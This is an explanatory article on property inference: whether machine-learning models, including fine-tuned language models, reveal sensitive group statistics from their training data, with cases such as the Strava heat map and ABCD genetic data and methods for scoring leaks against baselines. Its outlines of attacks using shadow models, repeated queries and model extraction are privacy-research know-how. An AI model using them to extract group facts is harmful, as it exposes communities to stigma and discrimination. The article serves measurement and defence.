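# Measuring whether models reveal sensitive facts about groups from population training data

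## What is a group-level fact, and how can a model reveal one?

Organisations train machine-learning models on records from large numbers of people, such as hospital files, survey answers, search histories and location traces. Most research on the privacy of these models is about whether they expose information about individuals in the data. A smaller line of work, which began with a 2013 paper by Ateniese and colleagues, is about whether a model exposes information about the group as a whole, such as how many people in it have a certain disease. That information can be sensitive even though no individual is named.

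In a hypothetical case, a clinic serves a single named community and holds 5,000 patient records, of which 600, or 12%, show a stigmatised condition. The clinic has never published that figure. It uses the records to train a model that predicts which patients will miss their next appointment, and a scheduling company runs the model without ever seeing the records. Could the company still work out the 12%?

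The clinic's files are population data, which are records from many members of a population. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (De Cristofaro, 2020) describes how training turns such data into a model. A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes an input, here a patient's age, past visits and prescriptions, and returns an output, here the probability of a missed appointment. The training algorithm compares the model's predictions with what the patients did and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Once the error is small enough, the parameters stay fixed, and the clinic can hand over the model without the records. But a tester might still learn something from the parameters, because the records shaped them. The model being tested for leaks is called the target model.

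A group-level fact is a statement about a set of people taken together that names no individual. The usual example is a share, which Wang, Lin and Fanti (2026), in *QuanText*, write as

G(D) = (1/n) Σ g(x),

where D is the dataset, n the number of records, and g(x) equals 1 if record x shows the trait and 0 if it does not. For the clinic, G is 600/5,000, or 0.12. Other statistics count too. In Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, the examples include the average number of connections per person in a network.

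The figure of 12% can describe the 5,000 files or the community behind them, and researchers differ on which they want to protect. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, define the secret as the share in the dataset, while Suri and Evans define it as a property of the distribution the dataset came from. The difference matters because clinic patients are rarely a random draw from the community. People go to clinics because they are ill, so the share in the files may be well above the share in the community. If the patients were a random draw from a much larger community, the difference would hardly matter, since the standard error of a 12% share in 5,000 records is about half a percentage point.

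### Three questions for one model

Suppose someone at the scheduling company is curious about Ana, who lives in the community, and about the community itself. They could use the model to try to answer three different questions.

Membership inference means working out whether Ana's record is among the 5,000. It can work because a model often fits the records it was trained on a little better than records it was not trained on. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes one of the simplest tests, in which an attacker guesses "member" whenever the model's error on the record is below a threshold. For the clinic's model, a correct "yes" shows only that Ana is a patient, which her neighbours may already know. If the clinic had trained a model on the 600 alone, a correct "yes" would reveal her diagnosis. Domingo-Ferrer (2025) singles out this kind of case in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks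 Against Machine Learning?*

In attribute inference, the company uses the model to guess an unknown trait of Ana's, such as whether she has the condition, from things it already knows about her, perhaps her age and her street.

Property inference, also called distribution inference, uses a trained model to estimate a statistic of its training data or of the population the data came from, such as the share of records that show the condition. This statistic describes the group rather than Ana herself.

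Papers use the terms "attribute inference" and "property inference" inconsistently. Suri and Evans note that some papers use "attribute inference" for inferring what share of the training data has a given property. De Cristofaro's example of property inference is discovering that Alice appears in some of the photos Bob contributed to a gender classifier, which is closer to a fact about Alice than to a statistic.

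A model can reveal little about Ana and still reveal the share of patients who have the condition. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), which studies records that a data holder has transformed to hide their contents, explains that the noise in weak evidence about individuals can average out over a large batch. For example, suppose the clinic sends a contractor its 5,000 records in scrambled form, and the contractor has a guessing rule that is right for 70% of the patients with the condition and 70% of those without it. The rule flags about 420 of the 600 patients with the condition and 1,320 of the other 4,400. Only 24% of the flagged patients have the condition, so a flag on Ana's record is poor evidence that she has it. But a contractor who knows the rule's error rates can solve 1,740 = 0.7N + 0.3(5,000 − N), which gives N = 600, with a standard error of roughly 80 patients,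 or 1.6 percentage points.

The distinction between individual and group questions becomes less clear as groups shrink. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (Abascal, Berrios and colleagues, 2025) discusses intermediate cases, where an attacker tries to learn whether a subgroup's data, or one person's whole collection of data, was used in training. If the subgroup is a single household, the answer exposes that household. Domingo-Ferrer describes the extreme case, where a model is trained on health measurements from one person's phone, so any property of the dataset is a property of that person.

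Outside such cases, Domingo-Ferrer sees little privacy risk in property inference because it targets no particular subject. His examples from the literature do look harmless: whether a classifier's training data included Google traffic, whether its training images were noisy, and whether an image generator was trained mainly on images of white men. A stigmatised disease in a named community is a harder case for his view. Huang and colleagues give a similar example, suggesting that a hospital with many HIV patients may keep that fact quiet to prevent stigma.

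### Three routes to exposure

The 12% figure can affect people outside the clinic in several ways, and the possible remedies depend on which one is happening.

**The model leaks a statistic of its dataset.** If the clinic runs a regional programme for the condition, 12% of the patients in its files might have it, compared with only 4% of the community. A company that extracts the 12% figure has learned about the clinic's patient mix. The figure would change if the clinic retrained the model on 5,000 other residents.

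**The model has learned a true regularity of the population.** Suppose that 12% is about right for the whole community, and that people with the condition tend to skip morning appointments because their medicine makes them drowsy. A good model will learn this pattern, as the clinic built it to do, and so would a model trained on 5,000 other residents.

**Someone applies the regularity to people who were never in the data.** An insurer hears of the 12% and raises premiums for every address in the community, including those of people who have never visited the clinic. This step requires no access to the model. De Cristofaro gives the example of a model whose training uncovers a strong correlation between visible features and a predisposition to some disease. Anyone who knows of the correlation can then look at a stranger and infer something about the stranger's genome. He adds that no useful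 model can avoid revealing something about the people to whom its users apply it. If the 12% came from the specialist programme, the insurer's inference is wrong as well as intrusive, and the community's premiums are based on three times its true rate.

Dataset leaks should be easy to tell apart from learned regularities in principle, because only the leaks change with a fresh set of records. Statisticians use a similar test for synthetic data, which are artificial records that a model generates to stand in for real ones. Snoke (2026) explains in *How Should We Measure Empirical Risk when Synthesizing Population Data?* that they compare how accurately someone can guess the traits of people in the data and of people left out. By this reasoning, the release has not added to the risk if the guesses are no better for people in the data.

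That test is of little use to the clinic. Snoke objects that it needs outsiders, and "in a population, there is no one outside the data". A clinic that treats nearly everybody in one community has few outsiders to compare with its patients. Even where outsiders exist, a fact that holds across the whole community improves guesses about insiders and outsiders alike, so the comparison shows no difference and the test misses the kind of disclosure that concerns the group. Snoke concludes that somebody has to decide, as a matter of policy, which inferences are acceptable, perhaps according to the size of the group or the harm that could follow.

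Suri and Evans note at the start of their paper that statistical machine learning aims to capture the statistics of a distribution, so an attack that recovers those statistics is hard to distinguish from ordinary use. The clinic's model is an example. Suppose patients without the condition miss 10% of their appointments and patients with it miss 30%. The overall rate of missed appointments is 12.4% with 12% of patients affected, and would be 11% with 5% affected. An accurate model must get that overall rate right, so a company that knows the 10% and 30% figures from elsewhere can average the model's predictions over a typical set of patients and solve for the share who have the condition.

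*Distribution inference risks* (Hartmann, Meynent and colleagues, 2022) explains that when the same inputs predict different outcomes in two candidate populations, the perfect model for one differs from the perfect model for the other, so the best-fitting model reveals the most about which population it was trained on. The paper's example is a sports retailer whose recommendation model links June, July and August with surfboard sales, which shows that its customers are in the northern hemisphere. The retailer could hide this only by making worse recommendations.

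One way to decide which group facts a model may contain is by its purpose. Huang and colleagues argue that the secrets people care about in practice are often unrelated to the model's task. For example, a customer-service model does not need to reflect how much customers earn. By that standard, the clinic's model may contain facts about attendance but none about disease. This seems the most workable distinction available, but it holds only when the secret and the task are separate. Wang and colleagues note that removing every record that mentions diabetes may leave the distribution of patients' ages largely unchanged, so someone can still estimate the share of diabetics from it. Similarly, a condition that affects whether patients attend appointments is tied to the clinic's task.

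### What the tester can see

How much a tester can recover also depends on access, for which researchers use three levels.

With black-box access, the tester can only send queries and read the answers. At the scheduling company, an employee could enter data for invented patients and record the predicted probabilities. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical, since they use the same interface as ordinary users.

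Grey-box access adds knowledge of the training procedure and a supply of similar data. NIST uses the term for a range of situations. Huang and colleagues define it more precisely: the tester knows the training method and the size of the dataset, and has a set of comparable records in which only the share with the trait differs. A neighbouring hospital might have this kind of access. It could train its own appointment models, called shadow models, on sets of records in which 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of patients have the condition. It could then record how the models' outputs vary with the share and see which of them the clinic's model most resembles.

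With white-box access, the tester also has the model's internal parameters, as the company would if the clinic gave it the model file to run on its own machines. NIST's definition is broader and includes the training data, because it describes a worst case for every kind of attack. Under that definition, property inference would be unnecessary, because the tester could calculate the property directly from the records.

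These levels of access offer less protection than they seem to. NIST describes model extraction, in which an attacker sends many queries and uses the answers to build a working copy of the model. The attacker can then use the copy for attacks that need more than query access.

### Unequal risk to individuals

Group-level exposure is easily confused with a separate finding, that attackers can single out members of minorities more easily than other people. The most prominent recent evidence for that finding comes from *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (*Nature*, June 2026), in which Knolle, Menten and colleagues ran membership inference against models built on seven medical datasets, including images, electrocardiograms and electronic health records. Earlier studies had measured the average risk across all patients and, according to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are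 greater than previously thought*, found results no better than chance. Knolle and colleagues instead measured the risk for each patient. The attacks failed for a large proportion of the data but linked some patients to a model with nearly 100% certainty, according to the Technical University of Munich's *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026).

Patients from under-represented groups were more exposed. Nature Asia lists people with rare diseases, people from a racial or socioeconomic minority, and people of the gender less common in the data. Ntumba, writing for Imperial College London, adds that the number of patients at high risk rose as the models became larger and more complex.

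*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) also found that the smallest subpopulations were the most exposed across all its datasets and models, even with algorithms meant to make the models fairer. In *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks*, Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) found significant differences between subgroups in realistic settings, but they cautioned that naively applying existing attacks to small subgroups can overstate the gap.

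In all of these studies, the secret is still one person's presence in the data, and the group only helps predict whose presence a model will reveal. A patient with a rare trait tends to stand out because few other records resemble hers, whereas a group's share tends to become easier to estimate as records accumulate. The clinic's model could therefore reveal the 12% without exposing any patient, or expose one unusual patient without revealing the 12%. Knolle's co-author Georg Kaissis recommends differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's record can change the output of a computation, but Wang and colleagues observe that its noise largely cancels out in aggregate and leaves the shares close to their original values.

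## When does a true fact about a group harm its members?

Suppose the scheduling company works out that 12% of the clinic's patients have the condition, and other people learn the figure. This can harm people in the community in several ways, most of which do not depend on anyone knowing who the 600 patients are.

The most direct harm is stigma. If people learn that a medical condition is more common in a community, employers or neighbours may start to avoid anyone from that community, although most of the people they avoid do not have the condition.

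Companies may also offer worse terms to everyone they think belongs to a group, like the insurer that raised premiums for the whole community. Suppose the condition costs that insurer $5,000 a year per patient. If the insurer believes 4% of residents have it, the expected cost is 0.04 × $5,000 = $200 per resident. If it comes to believe the share is 12%, the expected cost is $600. An insurer that cannot tell who is ill will want to charge every resident $400 more, including Ana, even though it has learned nothing about her own health. Similarly, once researchers had linked smoking to cancer, insurers could charge all smokers more, including those who would never fall ill. Lenders can do the same to people their software has grouped together, so one member's default makes loans more expensive for the rest. Police who hear that an offence is common in a district may stop more of its residents,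 most of whom have done nothing wrong.

*Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes, 2026) uses a documented case of worse terms in hiring as its main example. Amazon trained software to rank job applicants, using résumés it had received in earlier years, when men dominated the industry. The software then marked down résumés that suggested the applicant was a woman, for instance by mentioning that she had captained a women's football team. It had learned a true fact about past applicants and applied it to new ones, which put women at a disadvantage without anyone needing to extract that fact from the software.

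Some facts can hurt a group even if no outsider acts on them. Research can contradict a community's own account of who its people are and where they came from. This happened when scientists used blood samples from the Havasupai, a Native American tribe in Arizona, to study ancient migrations.

Outsiders can act on a group fact only if they can tell who belongs to the group. An insurer can do this from an address if the clinic's community lives in one place, but would find it much harder if the members were spread across a city. The fact must also differ from what outsiders already believed. If every insurer had already assumed 12%, the leak would not change anyone's premium.

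### The Strava heat map

A fact about a group can also reveal where its members are and what they do. Strava, a fitness app that records where people run and cycle, published a world map that glowed brighter where its users exercised more. The map drew on data from 27 million subscribers, according to DW's *Running app too revealing?* (2018). International Business Times reported that Strava called the map "an aggregated and anonymized view" of more than a billion activities and said it excluded those users had marked as private.

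In January 2018 Nathan Ruser, an Australian conflict analyst, noticed that US military bases were clearly visible on Strava's heat map. According to Fortune (2018), they stood out because almost the only people likely to wear an expensive fitness tracker in a war zone are soldiers and aid workers. In North America and Europe, so many people wear trackers that the map is hard to read by eye. Other researchers soon pointed to a French base in Niger and an Italian one in Djibouti, according to WIRED's *Strava Data Heat Maps Expose Military Base Locations Around the World* (2018). Many of these sites were already public knowledge, but the map added information about movement, and insurgents could have used the bright lines along patrol routes to plan attacks.

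Bellingcat's *How to Use and Interpret Data from Strava's Activity Map* (2018) points out that the map exposed even routes that only one person had taken, such as a single soldier's patrol path. But the bases showed up brightly because many soldiers' routes overlapped, and leaving out names did nothing to hide the bases. A soldier who stopped sharing his runs would have done little to hide his base if everyone else there kept sharing theirs.

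The US defence secretary ordered a review of the rules on fitness trackers, and by May 2018 Strava had blurred the paths on its heat map, according to the University of Hawaii–West Oahu's *Strava Fitness App’s Global Heatmap Reveals Sensitive Locations* (2018). That August the Pentagon banned tracking functions wherever the military was conducting a specific mission, Running with Miles (2018) reported. According to Triathlon Magazine's *Pentagon restricts Strava use*, the ban was not directly related to the heat map.

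### Children's genetic data and claims about race

The facts exposed in the Strava case were true, but a more recent case, involving genetic data from US children, is more complicated. *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’* (McIntire, 2026), a New York Times investigation, traces the data to two studies. The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study gave more than 11,000 children regular brain scans and clinical tests and took DNA samples. A Philadelphia study collected similar information from about 9,500 children. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) holds the records, with names removed, and shares them with researchers whose proposals it approves.

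In 2018 Bryan Pesta, then a management professor at Cleveland State University, applied for the Philadelphia data, saying he wanted to study sex differences in brain size and cognitive ability. A collaborator had told him by email that this would be "a sneaky way" to get data for research on race and intelligence. Pesta, who denies misleading the NIH, analysed the records at home. He and his colleagues had no oversight from a research ethics board, according to Derrington's *Open Science, Counterscience, and the Limits of Trust*. In August 2019 he and three co-authors published a paper claiming that people of mixed race were more intelligent if they had more European ancestry, and that genes were probably the reason.

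The following month, the NIH ordered him to stop work on the Philadelphia data. About a year later, while its investigation was still open, it approved his request for the ABCD data. In 2021 it suspended his access for three years, the most severe penalty it had ever imposed, and Cleveland State fired him in 2022. The NIH now requires people who use the ABCD data to take training in responsible use and pass a test.

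By then the claims were circulating. McIntire counts at least 16 papers by the group. One collaborator's social media post, with a chart citing the ABCD Study, had 670,000 views. Chatbots including ChatGPT and Grok have cited some of the papers in answers about race and intelligence.

The scientists who run the ABCD Study dispute part of this account in *Good open science improves the lives of America's youth*. They say that Pesta published no articles using ABCD data, and that someone he had shared the data with posted the material on social media, preprint sites and minor outlets. This is compatible with McIntire's count, which covers the whole group. The scientists also stress that nobody breached confidential information, and the *Letter to ABCD Participants and Parents* assures families that the data contained no names, addresses or birthdays. The scientists had not told families about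 the misuse earlier, partly because they did not want to spread the claims. Several families told McIntire that they would never have taken part if they had known people could use the data to promote racial division.

Removing names does not stop people from using data against a group. The study hid the children's identities, but its scientists still say that the misuse "disproportionately harms individuals from marginalized communities".

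The case is weaker evidence that *true* group facts do harm, because mainstream geneticists reject the claims. One paper ranked ethnic groups by intelligence using samples that included only 17 Pacific Islander and 24 Vietnamese children. The only socioeconomic information in the Philadelphia data was the parents' education, so the analysis could not account for income. Even when a sample is large enough to give an accurate average, people can explain that average wrongly. Outsiders might take the 12% in the clinic's community as proof that residents neglect their health, when the cause is contaminated water.

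### Does the right belong to the group or to its members?

If there is a right to keep the 12% private, it could belong to the patients as individuals or to the group. Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot (2017), in *Group Privacy*, distinguish "their" privacy, which is the sum of the members' individual privacy, from "its" privacy, which belongs to the group as a whole. "Its" privacy is like the weight of a pile that is heavy even though each thing in it is light. The clinic's figure is closer to this second kind, since 12% describes the patients together and none of them separately.

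Taylor and colleagues argue that sorting people into groups can itself infringe a group's privacy, even if the members never find out about it. Software now does much of this sorting. One objection is that groups are too fluid to hold rights. The passengers on a bus, for example, are a different group after every stop. Taylor and colleagues reply that people create every group by choosing a property. Someone looking for children on the bus and someone looking for pensioners will find different groups among the same passengers.

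Group rights are hardest to accept for groups that exist only because an algorithm created them, such as dog owners in Wales aged 38 to 40 who exercise regularly. These people have never met as a group and do not know they belong to one. Some philosophers would still give the group a right, because they think something can have interests that others must respect even if it cannot act for itself. The right would protect the group's identity, meaning the description that others build of it and act on, from changes that nobody in the group knew about or wanted. A strong version would let the group control how companies process the data. A weaker version would only require companies to tell people how they have been classified. Since the dog owners cannot organise a complaint, somebody would have to complain for them, as in a US class action, where one plaintiff can sue on behalf of everyone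 who bought the same faulty car.

Critics of this view point out that "group privacy" can mean two things. The first is keeping a shared secret, as a football team does when it huddles to agree on the next play. Such groups have common purposes and can decide whom to tell, so they plausibly hold rights as groups. The second is that outsiders cannot infer sensitive things about the members from the available data. The 12% falls under the second meaning, because the patients do not know the figure themselves and so are not keeping it secret.

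An absolute right against inference would be unreasonable. Smokers could have used it to block the research that linked smoking to cancer, which would have harmed everyone who might later have started smoking. People also draw inferences without meaning to, and they cannot have a duty to avoid something they cannot help. The critics accept that there may be a limited right to be protected from inference as far as possible without unreasonably burdening others. When software has assembled a group, though, they think the right would belong to its individual members, because the group has no will or purpose of its own.

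Asgarinia (2024), in *Limiting Access to Certain Anonymous Information*, also denies that such groups have a right to privacy, but she thinks others can still wrong them. In her hypothetical case, researchers find that 88% of people with a certain pattern of purchases are gay, and a repressive government uses the pattern to deny people jobs and education. She argues that the government has a duty to leave this information alone because the people in the group are vulnerable, whether or not the group has any rights.

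Unlike the dog owners or the shoppers, the clinic's community has a name, members who know they belong to it, and perhaps a council that can speak for it. The arguments against rights for algorithmic groups therefore leave open whether this community could hold a right over the 12%.

If each member held the right separately, Ana could waive hers, but publishing the figure would also expose her neighbours, so her permission would not be enough. If the community held the right, a council could decide for everyone, but it might suppress a figure that patients wanted to publish to win funding for treatment. Neither arrangement is fully satisfactory. The harm falls on the members, but only a collective body could sensibly give permission, and many groups have no such body. For those groups, a duty like Asgarinia's seems more useful than a right that nobody can exercise.

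### Is it a privacy risk at all?

Domingo-Ferrer argues that property inference poses no significant privacy risk because it doesn't meet statisticians' definitions of disclosure. Identity disclosure means linking a record to a person. Attribute disclosure means working out a particular person's confidential trait with great precision. Learning that 12% of patients have a condition does neither, since anyone who concluded that a given patient had it would be wrong 88% of the time. Domingo-Ferrer accepts that leaking such a property may embarrass the model's producer, but he also worries about unnecessary protection, because differential privacy can reduce a model's accuracy by double digits. According to Help Net Security's *The privacy panic around machine learning is overblown*, he regards property inference as an auditing tool that could show that a producer had trained a model on unrepresentative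 data.

By Domingo-Ferrer's definition, he is right about the clinic. But his argument gets weaker as the share of the group with the sensitive trait rises. In Asgarinia's example, a guess that someone in the group is gay would be right 88% of the time, and if the share were 100%, the fact about the group would be a fact about every member. Domingo-Ferrer's own definitions allow for this, because he counts it as attribute disclosure if all the records that might belong to a person show nearly the same confidential value, even when nobody can tell which record is theirs.

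Cofone and colleagues take a much wider view. They describe three forms of harm from group-based inference:

- Someone feeds a person's data into a model to infer something intrusive about that person, who need not have been in the training data.
- Someone draws correct inferences about a group and, by extension, about its members. A company that holds data on its users' sexual orientation, for example, could learn patterns that identify other people as queer.
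- Someone draws false inferences about people from biased data.

They argue that the usual legal remedies, which give individuals control over their own data, cannot reduce any of these harms.

Only the harm from correct inferences about a group bears directly on Domingo-Ferrer's claim. A model that guesses Ana's diagnosis from her own records performs attribute inference, which he treats separately, and false inferences do not require a leak. But an insurer that extracts the 12% from the clinic's model and raises every resident's premium has drawn a correct inference about a group. Ana pays $400 more even though nobody has disclosed anything about her in particular.

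Much of the disagreement is about what "privacy" means. Domingo-Ferrer uses the word for protecting information about particular people. Cofone and colleagues use it for protection from harmful inferences more generally, although they concede that inaccurate inferences may not look like privacy harms "strictly speaking". *A Theory of Group Privacy* also favours a wide definition, arguing that others can limit people's autonomy by targeting the groups they belong to, without learning who those people are.

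In *What's Privacy Good for?*, Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan (2025) propose defining privacy as a shield against harms from the use of personal data. They asked 400 students about 14 possible harms from software that predicts who will drop out of a course or who should get a job. The students expected the use of demographic and personality data to lead to stereotyping and discrimination, but they were much less inclined to consider such data private. Gajavalli and colleagues take this as support for their definition. It could equally suggest that people already distinguish privacy from harm and can object to a use of data without calling it a privacy violation. Whether a harm is called a privacy violation still matters in practice, because most privacy laws cover only data about identifiable people.

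Neither Domingo-Ferrer's argument nor the documented cases establish whether extracting group facts from models leaves anyone worse off. Strava published its map, Pesta's group had the records themselves, and Amazon's software disadvantaged women without anyone extracting a statistic from it. Better evidence would be a case in which someone learned a true fact about a group from a model, could not have learned it elsewhere, and used it against the group's members.

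## How is a leak defined, scored and compared with what was already known?

Suppose an employee of the scheduling company studies the clinic's model and correctly concludes that about 12% of the patients have the condition. One correct guess is weak evidence of a leak. The employee may have been lucky, or may have read that 10% of people in the region have the condition and guessed a little higher. To find out whether such models leak, researchers train many of them on data in which they set the secret themselves. A tester guesses the secret for each model, and the researchers compare the guesses with what someone could have guessed without a model.

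### The distribution inference game

Suri and Evans define a leak through a game between a trainer and a tester, which they adapted from an earlier game for membership inference. For the clinic, it would go like this:

1. The tester names two candidate populations of patients that differ only in the secret. In one, 5% of patients have the condition; in the other, 12% do.
2. The trainer tosses a fair coin and hides the result. Tails means 5% and heads means 12%.
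3. The trainer draws a set of records from the population that the coin picked and trains a model on them.
4. The tester receives the model, or the right to query it, and guesses how the coin fell.

In the paper's notation, D is a distribution that both players know, such as clinic patients in general, and G₀ and G₁ are functions that reweight it. The trainer draws the records from G₀(D) or G₁(D), depending on the coin flip. The tester may use any guessing rule. One of the simplest is to try the model on fresh patients from each candidate population and guess the one where it predicts better.

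Since blind guessing is right half the time, the score measures how far the tester improves on that. The tester's advantage is

Adv = |Pr(guess 12% when the truth is 12%) − Pr(guess 12% when the truth is 5%)|.

A tester who answers "12%" for 80% of the models trained at 12% and for 30% of those trained at 5% has an advantage of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If a fair coin decides which percentage a model is trained at, the advantage equals twice the accuracy minus one, so this tester is right 75% of the time. An advantage of 0 means the tester did no better than guessing.

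If nobody in one of the candidate populations has the trait, the game tests whether a group appears in the data at all. Abascal and colleagues treat this as a special case of property inference. For a small community, even being present in the data can be sensitive, for instance if the data come from an addiction clinic.

The game is simpler than most real attempts to learn a group fact, because the tester picks both candidates and one of them is always the truth. The scheduling company would have no reason to think that the share must be either 5% or 12%. The game's difficulty also depends on which candidates the tester picks. Suri and Evans point out that most earlier studies used shares that were far apart, and that the attacks often worked only when one of the shares was 0% or 100%.

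The fair coin is another simplification. Suppose a tester is right 95% of the time whichever way the coin falls, but in reality only one clinic in ten has a share of 12% and the rest have 5%. Out of 1,000 clinics, the tester will correctly answer "12%" for 95 and wrongly answer "12%" for 45, so a "12%" answer is right only 68% of the time.

The game also leaves out the most natural question, what the share is. Suri and Evans acknowledge this, although they test attacks that estimate a share directly. Hartmann and colleagues extended the game to cover such estimates. In their version, the trainer picks a share at random from a range, and the tester answers with a number. The advantage is the average error of the best possible guess without the model, minus the average error with it.

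The result depends heavily on the assumed range. If every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely, the best blind guess is 50%, which is off by 25 percentage points on average. A tester whose estimates are off by 5 points then has an advantage of 20 points. But 90% of a clinic's patients are unlikely to have a rare condition. If the range is instead 0% to 20%, the best blind guess is 10%, which is off by 5 points on average, and the same tester has no advantage.

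### How many records is a leak worth?

Accuracies from different games are hard to compare. As Suri, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Dissecting Distribution Inference*, explain, being right 95% of the time is much harder when the candidates are 50% and 51% than when they are 50% and 90%. To put attacks on a common scale, Suri and Evans introduced the leaked-sample equivalent, n_leaked. It is meant to be the number of records, drawn directly from the training distribution, that would tell a tester as much as the model did. For telling two shares apart, the formula is

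n_leaked = log(4ω(1 − ω)) / log(r),

where ω is the tester's accuracy. To find r, divide the smaller share by the larger one, do the same for the shares of people *without* the trait, and take whichever result is closer to 1.

For 95% accuracy in telling 50% from 52%, the numerator is log(0.19). The two ratios are 0.50/0.52 = 0.962 and 0.48/0.50 = 0.960, so r is the larger, 0.962, and n_leaked is about 42 records. The same accuracy in telling 50% from 100% gives fewer than 3 records. In the clinic's game, where the candidates are 5% and 12%, it gives about 22.

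Suri and Evans describe this number as equivalent to drawing that many records and applying the best possible statistical test. But they derive the formula from an upper limit on how accurate anyone could be with n records, so the number is only a minimum, and Suri and colleagues interpret it that way. A tester can need far more records. Someone who drew 42 actual records and knew that the share was either 50% or 52% would guess right only about 55% of the time. Reaching 95% would take roughly 6,800 records.

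The gap is so large because the derivation allows for every record favoring the same candidate. In an actual sample, a record with the trait is slight evidence for 52%, and a record without it is slight evidence for 50%. These nearly cancel out, leaving an average of about 0.0008 units of evidence per record on a natural-log scale, while the derivation allows for up to 0.039. The gap is smaller when the candidates are further apart. For 5% and 12%, the formula gives 22 records, and an actual sample would need about 160. So a score of one or two records, which is common in published tests, does not show that a model leaked almost nothing.

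For a tester who estimates one share directly, the formula is simpler and has no such gap:

n_leaked = p(1 − p) / (squared error),

where p is the true share. It follows from ordinary sampling theory. If someone draws n records and uses the share in the sample as an estimate, the squared error averages p(1 − p)/n, and solving for n gives the formula. Suppose the tester's estimate of the clinic's 12% is typically off by 2 percentage points. Then n_leaked is 0.12 × 0.88 / 0.02² = 264 records. Halving the error to 1 point quadruples the score to 1,056.

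The squared error has to be averaged over many models, because a single guess that happens to be exactly 12% has zero error and would make the score infinite. The formula also assumes that the secret is the share in the population the records were drawn from. If the secret is the share in the 5,000 files themselves, a tester could in principle recover 600 out of 5,000 exactly, and the score would exceed the number of files. In that case, the error in percentage points is a better measure.

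Scores from the two formulas are not directly comparable. When Suri and Evans estimated the share of girls and women in a set of hand X-rays, their attack had a score of 269 records, but the typical score was 15 when they used the same estimates to choose between two candidate shares.

### What could the tester have known anyway?

Neither formula accounts for what the tester knew before seeing the model. Suppose a health agency has published a figure of 10% for the region. Someone who guessed 10% for the clinic would be off by 2 points and would score 264 records without querying the model. Similarly, when Suri and Evans estimated the share of white people in census data, their attack scored 6 records, although its mean squared error of 0.091 was barely better than the 0.1 they expected from always guessing 50%.

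The remedy is to subtract a baseline, meaning what the tester could have estimated without access to the target model. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* does this for the average error:

improvement = baseline error − attack error.

If the public figure is off by 2 points, and the tester's estimate after studying the model is also off by 2 points, the model has added nothing. If the tester's error falls to half a point, the improvement is 1.5 points. A negative improvement means the tester's estimate was less accurate than the public figure.

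The tester should be allowed to combine the model's estimate with the public figure. Suppose the true rate is 12%, the agency's figure is 10% and the model's estimate is 14%. Each is off by 2 points, but their average is correct. A fair test therefore compares the best guess from public information alone with the best guess from public information and the model together.

A weak baseline makes a leak look larger than it is. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (Francis and Wagner, 2025) gives the example of a 2014 study in which Fredrikson and colleagues attacked a model that predicted doses of the blood thinner warfarin. The attack inferred an unknown trait of patients in the training data, and its precision was 22% better than a baseline that used only how common each value of the trait was. It was only 3% better than the same attack on patients outside the training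 data.

A dispute over the 2010 US census raised the same issue. In 2019, John Abowd of the Census Bureau reported that an attacker could correctly reconstruct the records of 46% of the population from published tables. Two years later, Ruggles and Van Riper showed that assigning traits at random from national statistics did about as well. Abowd also argued that the tables let attackers infer people's race and ethnicity, but Francis found that guessing the majority group in each census block did better. In a revised analysis in 2023, the Bureau excluded everyone in their block's majority group. It could still infer race and ethnicity with 95% precision, but only for 0.3% of the population.

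Francis and Wagner recommend a baseline that applies the best available prediction method to all the original data except the target person's record. This makes sense for individual privacy. If 98% of construction workers are men, guessing that a particular construction worker is a man reveals nothing specific to him. But the same baseline would hide a group-level leak, such as the 12% figure, because the data it uses already contain that figure. Snoke raised a similar objection to comparing people inside and outside the data.

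#### The imputation critique

Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, raised a similar objection to attribute inference in general. Imputation is the statistical practice of filling in a missing value from patterns in other records. If a survey omits someone's income, a statistician may estimate it from the person's age, job and address. An attacker who uses a model to guess a patient's ethnicity may be doing much the same thing, and might have guessed as well without the model.

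To check, they trained models on 50,000 Texas hospital records to predict which surgical procedure a patient had undergone. The attacker knew everything about 10,000 of those patients except their ethnicity, and also had some complete records of other patients to learn general patterns from. The attacker then picked the 100 of the 10,000 who seemed most likely to be Hispanic. About 28% of all patients were Hispanic. The table gives the share of the 100 picks that were correct.

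| Method | Attacker holds 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, no model | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Black-box attack | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| White-box attack | 64% | 51% | 50% |

Attackers with 5,000 records of their own gained almost nothing from the model, but white-box access doubled the success of those with 50. Jayaraman and Evans also tested several earlier black-box attacks and found that three of them usually did worse than always guessing the most common value.

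They conclude that most earlier attribute inference was really imputation. The models had revealed patterns in the population, and the risk was the same for people inside and outside the training data. This weakens the case that joining a dataset exposes a person's traits, but it supports the concern about groups, because property inference is used to learn population patterns. It also means that the size of a leak depends on what the observer already knows. A neighbouring hospital with thousands of similar records might learn little from the clinic's model, while a scheduling company with none could learn a lot.

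#### Untuned models and twins

Tests of language models need a further baseline, because the models have already learned from huge amounts of text before anyone fine-tunes them (trains them further on specialised data). Huang and colleagues therefore ran their attack on the same models before and after fine-tuning on conversations between patients and doctors, about 5% of which concerned mental disorders. For Pythia, an open model fine-tuned to answer patients' questions, the tester's estimate of that share was off by 1.84 points before fine-tuning and 1.82 points after. The fine-tuning data had therefore added essentially nothing to the estimate's accuracy, although the second result alone would have looked like a successful attack.

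A model trained from scratch has no untuned version that would make a useful comparison. The trainer can instead train a second model in the same way but without the community's data, and compare the two. This is similar to what Hartmann and colleagues call distributional membership inference, a game in which the tester has to say whether one party's records were in the training set.

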